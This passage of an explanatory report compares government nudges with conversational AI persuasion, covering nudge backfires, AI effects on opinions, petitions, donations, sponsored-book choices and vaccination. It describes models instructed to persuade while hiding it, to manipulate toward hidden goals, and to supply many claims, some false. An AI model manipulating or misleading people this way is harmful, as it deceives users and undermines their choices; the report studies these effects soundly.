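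Inside Higher Ed reported that one campaign contacted final-year school pupils who had applied through the Common Application, a form many colleges share. The other contacted current, former and prospective students in a large state system. The state campaign was closer to a government nudge, because a non-profit runs the Common Application.

The working paper *Nudging at Scale* (Bird, Castleman and colleagues, 2019) also reports that the campaigns failed for every subgroup of students and did not raise college enrolment. Changing the wording, timing or delivery method made no difference, and neither did offering one-to-one advice. The result on advice matters for government AI assistants because their promoters could easily assume that someone who ignores a reminder would respond to a conversation.

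Reminders work on people who have forgotten, but these students may have had other reasons for not applying. In one of the most successful trials in DellaVigna and Linos's academic sample, researchers used families' tax returns to fill in part of the same form. Doing part of a task for people may work when reminding them to do it does not.

A campaign with no effect wastes money and attention, but reminders can also drive people away. In *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) report a field experiment with a charity in which reminders increased donations but also led more people to leave the mailing list. They call the increase in departures substantial in their working paper of the same title (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016). The increase in donations may be less certain than the increase in departures, since DellaVigna and Linos list this paper among those with no statistically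 significant gain on the outcome they coded.

In a second experiment, donors were less likely to unsubscribe if the researchers promised them fewer requests in future, Daniels reported in *Follow Up Pitches Can Hurt Fundraising in the Long Run*. Donors apparently reacted to the messages they expected as well as the one they had just received.

No government was involved, but agencies also depend on people reading their messages. Suppose a reminder leads 14 more people in every thousand to claim a benefit, but leads 10 others to block the agency's messages. The reminder will look successful in a trial that measures only claims. Whether it did more good than harm depends on what those 10 people later miss, which could be a deadline, notice of a fine or a vaccination.

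Nudges can also do political damage by reducing support for stronger measures. In 2017 Thaler pointed out that critics who feared nudges would displace such measures could cite only an opinion article. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, who had co-written that article, then tested the idea. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, a post about their results, they report that introducing a green-energy nudge reduced support for a carbon tax across six studies. They attribute this to the nudge giving people false hope that the problem can be solved cheaply.

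The effect went away when researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, or that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. According to Carnegie Mellon University, people who learned how small the nudge's impact was still supported the nudge just as much. These experiments measured what people said they would support, and they don't show that any legislature has dropped a tax because of a nudge. Still, a minister could be tempted to use a well-worded prompt about Pension Credit as a substitute for paying it automatically. Publishing the expected gain, usually a percentage point or so, would make that choice harder to defend.

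### How common backfires are

The complete record of the two American nudge units is a better guide to how often nudges backfire than individual cases, which researchers and journalists pick for being striking. DellaVigna and Linos sorted the measured effects in their government and academic samples as follows.

| Measured effect | Nudge units | Academic journals |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, statistically significant | 116 (48%) | 40 (54%) |
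| Gain, not significant | 79 (33%) | 28 (38%) |
| Loss, not significant | 33 (14%) | 6 (8%) |
| Loss, statistically significant | 13 (5%) | 0 |
| Total | 241 | 74 |

About one government nudge in five had a negative estimated effect, but chance could account for many of these. If none of the 241 nudges had any effect, about six would still show a statistically significant negative effect by chance. Most nudges seem to have helped a little, so chance should produce fewer than six. At least half of the 13 significant negative effects are therefore probably real, which would be about 3% of the nudges tested. This calculation is rough because nudges in the same trial often share a control group, and one control group with unusually good results can make several of them look harmful.

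The 33 statistically insignificant losses are harder to interpret individually, but most are probably noise or very small harms. In DellaVigna and Linos's working paper model, roughly a quarter of the true effects in the larger, weaker group of nudges are negative, but only about 4% are losses of more than half a percentage point. Effects vary far more in the smaller group, so larger losses are possible there. One nudge in the record lowered its outcome by more than ten percentage points. The outliers noted in the working paper include a redesigned web page meant to encourage people to apply for a seat on a city board, which had a negative effect.

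None of the 74 academic nudges had a significant negative effect. This is weak evidence that nudges are safe, because the trials were small and their results were selectively published. An official who relied on journals could easily conclude that nudges never backfire.

The 5% figure from the government record counts only nudges that led fewer people to do what the agency wanted. It would not include other harms, such as people blocking the agency's messages afterwards, voters losing interest in a carbon tax, or British jobseekers' anger at a sham personality test. The share of nudges that did some kind of harm could therefore be higher.

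### Whether testing is an answer

Defenders of nudging can reply that testing revealed these failures. The Behavioural Insights Team made this argument about the photograph in *Applying Behavioural Insights to Organ Donation*, its 2013 report on the trial: without a test, "we may have done more harm than good." After the trial, the team dropped the photograph and adopted the best message. By October 2017, 25 GOV.UK pages carried that message, and 529,000 people had registered through them. Most would probably have registered anyway, since the plain request had produced nearly three-quarters as many sign-ups in the trial, but the remainder is still a large number for one sentence.

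Expert judgement is a poor substitute for a trial. DellaVigna and Linos showed people examples from a set of 14 government nudges and asked them to predict each one's effect. The predictions were only loosely related to the results, and people with experience of field experiments or nudge units predicted about as accurately as people without it.

The reply is weaker for Texas, where the state did not set up a trial. By 2020, at least 27 American states had shown death counts on their signs. In Illinois, the transport department, the state police and the public health department had all backed the idea. Most states show the count when a sign has nothing more urgent to display, which tends to be when the roads are safer, so an official who compared crashes with the message on and off would probably have concluded that it saved lives. Hall and Madsen could detect the harm because Texas happened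 to follow an unusual schedule. By the end of their data, the campaign had been running for more than five years.

Trials also have to be large enough to detect small effects. The organ-donor team planned for about 100,000 people per version to detect a change of 0.2 percentage points. With 10,000 per version, about the median for the American nudge units, it would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting the fall from 2.3% to 2.1%.

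Even a clear result may not change what an agency does. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that American city departments had run with a nudge unit. The departments used the tested nudge in later communications in only 27% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often agencies keep using a message that has failed, but it does suggest that evidence often has little influence once a trial is over. Testing protects against backfires only if the agency measures the right outcome, includes enough people and acts on the results.

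### What might change in a conversation

All of these cases involved fixed messages or policies, so applying them to state assistants is a matter of reasoning, not measurement.

Of these problems, a conversation seems most likely to reduce confusion. Visitors who wondered whether the people in the photograph were donors or patients had nobody to ask, but they could have asked an assistant. This helps only people who stay long enough to ask, though. The photograph drove people away before their first click, and an assistant's opening line could do so just as fast if it sounds like marketing.

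Distraction should also be less dangerous for someone typing a question than for someone driving at 70 miles an hour, but it could still do harm. If the pensioner writes that the heating has been cut off, a reply that opens with Pension Credit may make the emergency number easy to miss. A good assistant could deal with the emergency first and mention the benefit afterwards, which a sign or a leaflet can't do.

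An assistant could also leave out a comparison that would discourage a particular person. Doing this reliably would require personal records to show where that person stands, and accurate figures about everyone else. A language model could generate a false but reassuring statistic, a risk that an approved letter does not have.

Annoying people could do more harm when a government assistant does it than when a charity does. Someone who finds the assistant pushy may stop using it for tax, health and everything else, including questions on which the government had no wish to steer them, whereas someone who tires of a charity's reminders loses contact with only that charity. An assistant that follows up on unfinished tasks, as the British employment pilot could do, would need to be especially careful.

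The most serious new risk is that one faulty instruction can affect every user at once. Suppose an official, hoping to prevent wasted applications, adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to warn people that savings can affect a claim for Pension Credit. Pensioners with modest savings take the warning as a refusal and give up. If a letter contained the same mistake, the agency might discover it after the first batch, when people rang to complain. The assistant could repeat it in every relevant conversation as soon as the change went live. Once somebody noticed the mistake, the agency could correct it within minutes, which is impossible with letters already in the post.

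Harm from an AI assistant's nudges would be difficult to notice. Hall and Madsen had police reports that gave the time and place of each crash, and the organ-donor team could count sign-ups for each version of the page. An assistant words its warning differently for each person, in a private chat. If the warning leads a pensioner not to claim money, the pensioner is unlikely to complain, because they don't know the money was available.

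Officials might miss the harm if they only read samples of conversations, because each reply could look accurate and polite. They would need to compare claim rates between users who got the new instruction and similar users who did not. If the warning cut the share who claimed from 17% to 16%, a trial would need about 21,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That is far more people than had used GOV.UK Chat by its official launch.

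## How persuasive is conversational AI, and does it change what people do?

In two British experiments, a chat of about seven minutes with an AI system led roughly 13 to 20 more people in every hundred to sign a real petition. The average government nudge led 1.4 more people in every hundred to do what the agency wanted. The comparison favors the AI, because the researchers paid people to chat, whereas anyone who gets a letter can throw it away. But the petition results are important because agencies use nudges to change what people do, and until 2026 almost all research on AI persuasion measured what people thought after a conversation.

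### How far a conversation moves opinions

The largest study of conversational AI's effect on opinions is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. British adults rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The study covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Press accounts report almost 77,000 participants and a summary of the paper reports 42,357, probably because many people took part more than once.

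Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side, and 15.2 points among people who were initially opposed. These figures measure how far ratings moved, not the share of people who changed sides.

A model's persuasiveness depended less on its size than on its training and instructions. Using ten times more computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. Post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a large body of text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. In one version, researchers used 56,283 past conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would persuade. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

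Prompting the model achieved a similar result with much less effort. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, telling the model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points, and telling it to present plenty of facts and evidence moved them by almost 11. Officials who run a state assistant already write its system prompt, so they could make such a change in an afternoon. The best combination of model, training and prompt moved opinions by 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among opponents.

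In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues paired voters with a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that among more than 2,300 Americans, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Science News instead gives almost four points for Trump's chatbot and 2.3 for Harris's, so it isn't clear which side gained more. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than expected from campaign advertising. The effect was larger in Canada and Poland, where the team tested 1,530 and 2,118 people and opposing voters moved by about ten points.

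Few of these shifts changed which candidate a voter supported. The Spokesman-Review reported that about one in ten voters in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The technology site NoypiGeeks reported that about a third of the American effect remained a month later, compared with half in the British study of 707 issues.

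### Why facts persuade, and what they cost in accuracy

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation. Hackenburg's team called this information density and estimated that it explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between their experimental conditions. Lin and colleagues tested the idea more directly by preventing their chatbot from using facts, which made it far less persuasive.

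Many of the models' claims were inaccurate. An AI system with web search checked 466,769 of them and judged 81% accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive settings, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of the usual 5.6, and about 30% were inaccurate instead of 16%, which raised the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about one to roughly seven.

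The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the team told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. According to Rand, models make false claims because they eventually run out of accurate ones when pushed to supply more and more facts. He also pointed out that accurate claims can mislead by omission.

A state assistant that answers only from official guidance, as GOV.UK Chat does, has fewer facts to draw on, so it would probably persuade less and make fewer mistakes. The risk of mistakes would grow if an agency tuned its assistant to increase Pension Credit claims and checked only the number of claims. The easiest way to raise that number might be to tell pensioners more things, including some that are untrue.

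### Does it help to tailor the message?

The fear that AI would persuade by exploiting personal weaknesses predates most of the evidence. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) described a possible "manipulation machine" that would infer people's personalities from what they read and tailor political advertisements to them without human involvement.

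Later experiments give less cause for concern about tailoring messages to individuals than about using facts to persuade them. Hackenburg's team gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, education and politics too. They also trained models on personalised conversations. Both methods had only small effects. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. Hackenburg's much larger study, however, found that conversations persuaded significantly more than static AI-written messages.

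The evidence on tailoring is mixed. A 2024 study by Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), who cite that study in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, suggest that researchers may mean different things by personalisation.

These studies tailored arguments to people's politics or personality. None tested the type of personalisation a government is best placed to offer, which draws on official records. An assistant with access to those records could tell the pensioner, "You qualify, and you would get £40 a week." If this persuades the pensioner, it does so by giving them a fact they didn't have. Weak results for tailored political messages are therefore a poor reason to expect weak results from this kind of message.

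### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the two petition experiments, which were run in September 2025 and March 2026 with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked with a leading AI model about one of eight causes, such as protecting trees, lifting the ban on work for asylum seekers or ending the use of facial recognition, except for a control group, who talked with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign a real petition on the sponsoring organisation's website. The researchers counted people as signing only if they entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and pressed the button.

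| Outcome | Effect of the persuasive conversation |
|---|---|
| Signed the petition, 2025 | +12.8 pp |
| Signed the petition, 2026 | +19.7 pp |
| Share of a cash bonus given to the organisation, 2025 | +4.9 pp (about 8p) |
| Kept a donation with the organisation when offered another charity, 2025 | +11.3 pp |
| Directed a 25p donation to the organisation, 2026 | +6.1 pp |

The 2025 experiment also let people raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked with the persuasive AI clicked 2.3 times more on average, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

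The 2025 and 2026 results give no evidence that the conversations that changed opinions more also produced more signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation in the 2025 experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. Across eight persuasion strategies in 2026, it was 0.18. Both figures are very imprecise because they rest on so few data points. The second is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one, so these results don't rule out a correlation.

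The evidence from factual prompts is more convincing. In 2025, instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other persuasive prompts, but both raised signing by 12 or 13 points. In 2026, the factual strategy was again among the best at changing opinions but came last on signatures. People who felt they had learned a lot tended to be in the conditions that changed opinions, not the ones that got people to sign.

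The other strategies tested in 2026 included stirring emotion, asking people to imagine regretting inaction, describing them as the kind of person who acts, and leading them through a series of small commitments. All eight worked, with gains ranging from 16.2 points for facts about the issue to 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix every technique. "Implementation intentions", in which the model helps someone decide when, where and how they will act, gained 21.2 points. An agency could use this kind of planning prompt, such as "Which day will you ring?" in the pensioner's case, without arguing about the merits of claiming. The narrow range suggests that getting people into a conversation matters more than which technique the model uses.

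The result most relevant to government nudges is that signatures rose most among people who already supported the petition, while opinions moved most among those who had not. The conversations seem to have turned existing agreement into action, which is what most nudges are for. A typical reminder letter is aimed at someone who would be glad of the money but hasn't yet phoned. The pattern also fits the finding in *Scaling Nudges* that moderately motivated people respond more than unmotivated ones. It comes from an exploratory analysis and needs further testing, though the researchers checked that it did not arise simply because supporters' ratings had less room to rise.

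A pensioner who thinks benefits are for people who are worse off would first have to change their mind, and these experiments give less reason to expect that changing it would lead them to claim.

### How AI compares with skilled human persuaders

An agency may also want to know whether an AI conversation works better than one with a trained member of staff. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people across 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions.

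| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the policy questions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Still, no person in the first two experiments, debater or not, had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

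The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

Making the AI's replies shorter and slower was more effective. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, but an agency worried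 about undue influence on opinions could start by keeping replies short.

People's own judgment gave them little protection against false information. How much they suspected a conversation partner of lying or making things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, and false claims made them feel just as well informed as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. The published advantage of 14.7 "percentage points" therefore refers to the share of the £1 bonus donated. The proportion of participants who gave anything was 6 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers,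 a measure closer to how nudge units count success.

The donation gain was also much larger than the 8p in the 2025 petition experiment. That may be because the AI asked for the donation directly, whereas in the petition experiment it asked for a signature and the donation came afterwards. The AI also had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, which is different from giving background on an issue. It used no other strategy in this experiment, so we can't tell how much this one contributed. Canvassers may also do better in person, where tone and rapport matter more than typing speed.

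### Choices that are not political

Government assistants mostly deal with money, work and health, not petitions. A shopping experiment is in some ways closer to that work, because people came to it wanting something and the assistant influenced which option they chose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a real catalogue to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

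| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Random choice would have given 20%. Putting the sponsored books first, a standard nudge, therefore had a small effect, and no reliable effect in the search version. Arguing for the sponsored books nearly tripled the share of people who chose one. Labels made no statistically significant difference. Only about 22% of people who talked with the openly persuasive but unlabelled chatbot said they had noticed any bias, compared with 15% when the chatbot concealed its bias.

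People who had followed the chatbot's advice valued their book about as much as everyone else did. When offered $1 instead, roughly a third of people in every group kept the book. After they were told which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, so some people minded the sponsorship but most stood by their choice.

A reader choosing among unfamiliar novels has little reason to resist a recommendation, which probably explains much of the 39-point gap between persuasion and search. The result is weak evidence about whether an assistant could get the pensioner to claim a benefit. It is more relevant to a jobseeker choosing among training courses, or a parent asking America.gov how to invest for a child, who may also see several acceptable options and have no strong view.

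Researchers have studied health and finance less. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal, and another to pursue the hidden goal without deceiving anyone or inventing information. The control group read cards slanted in the same way. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, including decisions involving real money, but the results varied by subject and country. An agency can't assume that an effect on political opinions will carry over to medical choices, or that an American result will hold in India.

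They also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how persuasive it was. An official who searches transcripts for pushy language could therefore miss the conversations that influenced people most.

### How well the findings hold up

These studies are much less exposed to the selection that inflated the nudge literature. The researchers preregistered the main experiments on petitions, expert persuaders and books, filing their plans before collecting data, so they could not quietly switch to whichever outcome looked best. The samples were also large. In the 2026 petition experiment, about 8,000 people had a persuasive conversation and 2,000 had a neutral one. The measured gap was 19.7 points, and in groups this large, a gap of about 2.5 points would be statistically significant. The typical academic nudge trial could detect only effects more than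 twice that threshold.

The studies of political issues, petitions and expert persuaders share several authors, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable. However, other laboratories did find effects on behaviour in the book experiment and the DeepMind tests.

A more serious limitation is that participants were a captive audience. If only 7 in every 100 people an agency contacted went on to have the conversation, a gain of 19.7 points among them would come to 1.4 points across everyone contacted, no better than the average nudge. A state assistant partly avoids this problem because its users come to it. But they come for an answer, and GOV.UK Chat's early users asked roughly two questions each, while the petition conversations lasted nearly five exchanges. The models in the petition conversations were also told to conceal that they were trying to persuade. Disclosing this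 might weaken the effect, but the results for labelled books and for voters who knew what the chatbot was doing suggest that some effect would remain.

The actions also required little effort or sacrifice. Signing a petition takes a minute, and participants donated money the researchers had just given them. Claiming Pension Credit, by contrast, can mean finding bank statements and answering questions about savings. The petition experiments hint that effects shrink as the effort grows, since the conversations increased signatures much more than cash gifts or tedious clicking, though this may also be because the AI was asking for signatures. Even the offer of a good conversation can fail when the task is hard, as with the American students who ignored offers of one-to-one help with their aid forms.

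Finally, most of the outcomes came within minutes of the conversation. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to their participants. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's conversation nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but one would expect the effects to fade.

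As with defaults, fading effects should matter less for a one-off act, such as a benefit claim, than for something a jobseeker has to do every week. Nobody has yet shown whether a person's tenth conversation with an assistant works as well as the first.

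## Do AI-delivered public messages beat what governments already send?

The evidence so far does not show that AI-delivered messages reliably work better than the letters, leaflets and texts governments already send. In the strictest comparison, parents who discussed a vaccine with an AI chatbot were no keener to vaccinate their children afterwards than parents who read official information about it. Trials in mainland China and Hong Kong had better results, but one compared its chatbot with ordinary local publicity and the other used a system that did not write its own replies. The petition experiments don't test this, because their control group had a neutral chat instead of an ordinary government message.

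### A chatbot against official information

The human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine prevents about 90% of the cancers linked to the virus, but many parents put it off. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change their minds. In March and April 2025, the researchers recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who had an eligible child and either had not vaccinated that child or weren't sure whether they had. On average, they put their likelihood of vaccinating within a year at 27 out of 100.

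One group got no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading roughly 600 words from their own country's health authority. The other two groups spent at least three minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Both chatbots were instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for hesitating. One wrote in the model's usual style, while the other kept to three sentences a message.

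| Effect on intention, compared with no message | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official materials | d = 0.53 | Still raised | d = 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | d = 0.48 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chatbot, short replies | d = 0.33 | Still raised | No clear effect |

The official materials did at least as well as either chatbot at first, and only their effect was still detectable at 45 days. This doesn't prove that they worked better than the chatbots at 45 days, since a result that just reaches statistical significance may hardly differ from one that just misses it. The chatbots had information about each parent's main worry and could answer questions, but these advantages produced no visible benefit. Parents also chose to spend over a minute longer with the usual-style chatbot than with the official text.

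No group reported more vaccinations than the control group, and American parents in the chatbot and reading groups were no more likely to click on a link for booking at a pharmacy. But the vaccination result is only weak evidence of no effect. By day 45, about 9% of the parents still responding said their child had been vaccinated. With around 220 parents left in each group, the trial was likely to detect a rise only if it was about nine percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed an effect several times larger than the average nudge's.

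Parents were also more likely to drop out with the chatbots than with official materials. Sehgal and colleagues report that 72 parents in the chatbot groups, about one in eight of those who began the session, left before saying how likely they were to vaccinate. In the group with official materials, nine did, or one in 32. All of the parents were paid the equivalent of $18 an hour, and unpaid users would presumably give up sooner.

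### Two chatbots that raised vaccination

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with 2,671 parents of girls at middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province. The researchers randomly assigned 90 school classes to a chatbot and 90 to usual care, meaning any existing local promotion. The chatbot combined GPT-4 with a database of information from Chinese health authorities, much as GOV.UK Chat draws on official guidance. Parents could use it at any time for two weeks, and the researchers re-sent the link every four days.

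By the end, 7.1% of the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the usual-care group. The gain of 5.3 percentage points is nearly four times that of the average nudge, but most of it came from bookings, which parents reported themselves. Official records showed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the usual-care group, a gain of about 1.2 points, which is close to what an ordinary letter achieves. The bookings still deserve some weight because families had to pay for the vaccine, and the version they preferred usually had a waiting list of six months or more, so few could have got it within two weeks.

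The chatbot had a much larger effect on an earlier step, consulting a health professional about the vaccine. In the chatbot group, 49% of parents did so, compared with 18% in the other group. Parents' stated willingness to vaccinate did not improve relative to the usual-care group.

*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 374 people in Hong Kong aged 65 or over who could have a free pneumococcal vaccine but had never taken it. Once a month for four months, a WhatsApp chatbot asked people in one group whether they intended to get the vaccine and how soon. Those with no intention saw a video of a doctor explaining the risks of the disease, and those considering it saw one about the vaccine's safety. Those who were ready got the location, opening hours and contact details of nearby hospitals, and the chatbot asked them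 to select when and where they would go. The comparison group received a monthly video of the same doctor giving information the government already publicises.

A year after the last session, 29.4% of the chatbot group had received the vaccine, compared with 18.7% of the video group, a difference of 10.7 percentage points (interval 2 to 19). Every vaccinated person had sent in a receipt. None of the other vaccine trials measured behaviour as carefully or for as long.

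But this trial is weak evidence about modern AI, because the system followed fixed rules and answered questions by matching keywords to prepared answers. Only 70 of the 187 people in the chatbot group asked it anything. Most of the gain probably came from finding out how far each person had got and offering the next step, which a well-designed series of text messages could also do.

Letters have had large effects on uptake of the same vaccine. *Direct Mail to Older Adults at Risk for Pneumococcal Disease* (Halsey, 2025) describes a French campaign that wrote to high-risk patients aged 65 or over and to their family doctors. Vaccination coverage rose by 9.5 percentage points among these patients and by 1.9 points in a matched group, a difference of 7.6 points. The study matched the groups instead of assigning people at random, so its estimate is less secure than the one from Hong Kong.

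Some vaccine chatbots have not helped, or may have done harm. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* (2023) reports trials with 2,045 people in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore, run in 2022, before the current language models. Among adults responsible for a child in Hong Kong, 26% became less accepting of the vaccine after a week with the chatbot, compared with 12% of those without it. But in Thailand, the chatbot group was less likely to lose confidence that the vaccine worked. Trials with several groups and outcomes will produce some odd results by chance, so neither finding alone is strong evidence.

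### Personalised advice on saving energy

Unlike vaccination, which takes one or a few appointments, saving energy takes daily effort. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent weekly messages for five weeks to 233 students in dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing. One group got a link to a plain text report of their electricity and hot-water use, and another got the same report as an image. A third group got the image plus advice written by an OpenAI model, which used each student's circumstances, recent readings and earlier messages to suggest specific changes and estimate the savings. A researcher checked every suggestion for safety before it was sent.

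Students who got the AI advice used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room per day than those who got the text report, a reduction of about 22%. They also used 0.49 kilowatt-hours less than the image group, so the advice seems to have mattered more than the layout. They used 3.6 litres less hot water a day in the shower than the text group, but that difference could be due to chance, and the difference from the image group was only one litre.

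These savings are large for an information campaign, but there are reasons for caution. The students looked up their readings on a university website and sent them to the chatbot. The researchers had stopped asking for screenshots because a pilot had shown no systematic errors, and a consistency check on the electricity figures flagged fewer than 1%. Still, students who had just received personal advice on saving electricity might have been tempted to underreport their use. Missing and invalid readings reduced the electricity sample to 169 students. Since every group got some kind of message, the trial can show only what the advice added to a weekly report.

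The advice cost about $8 per student in model fees and saved about $2 worth of electricity and water. Li and colleagues note that models have become much cheaper since.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | What the AI or chatbot group got | What the comparison group got | Outcome | Difference | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | One chat of at least three minutes | Official information | Intention to vaccinate | No gain | 45 days |
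| Hou and colleagues | Two weeks' access, with reminders | Usual local promotion | Vaccination or booking | +5.3 pp | Two weeks |
| Wang and colleagues | Four monthly sessions, rule-based | Four monthly videos | Vaccination, with receipt | +10.7 pp | A year after the last session |
| Li and colleagues | Five weekly messages with advice | Five weekly reports | Electricity per room | −0.56 kWh a day | Five weeks |

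Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the comparison groups. If Sehgal's team had compared their chatbots only with no message, they could have reported a clear success. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," said Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author, in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*. Hou's usual-care group received only the promotion already under way, which was easier to beat.

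Even a comparison with official material can be uneven. In another American trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, a chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate more than an official brochure did. But Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and that the outcome was measured in the same session. On other subjects, AI-written messages have also failed to outperform plain facts. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared letters from an imagined future person or child with a factual report on climate change. The letters had no detectable effect on parents' support for climate policies or willingness to donate to a reforestation charity, and personalising them made no difference.

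Length of contact seems to explain less than one might expect. Parents in Hou's trial had the chatbot for two weeks but typically opened it only once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about as long as the minimum in Sehgal's trial. The bigger difference may be that they could open it when they had a question and kept receiving new links to it. Hou's team acknowledges that the reminders alone may have increased parents' interest. In a fairer test, the other group would have received a link to an official web page on the same days.

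The successful systems also helped people with the next step. Wang's chatbot told people where to go and got them to choose a time. Hou's database covered clinic locations and how to book, and the AI advice in Beijing contained far more planning language than the plain reports. The chatbots in Sehgal's trial were instructed to encourage vaccination, but people still have to arrange an appointment after three minutes of encouragement. This suggests that a state assistant would help our pensioner more by finding the right form and listing the documents needed than by arguing that Pension Credit is worth having.

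The results also depend on what researchers measured. In Sehgal's trial, intentions rose but reported vaccinations did not, while in Hou's, bookings rose without a rise in willingness. Both results fit the petition experiments, in which the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. An agency could therefore pick the wrong version of its assistant if it judged them by asking users how likely they were to act.

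### From the people who chat to the whole population

A message can only influence people who pay attention to it, so its effect across a population is the share who pay attention multiplied by the effect on them.

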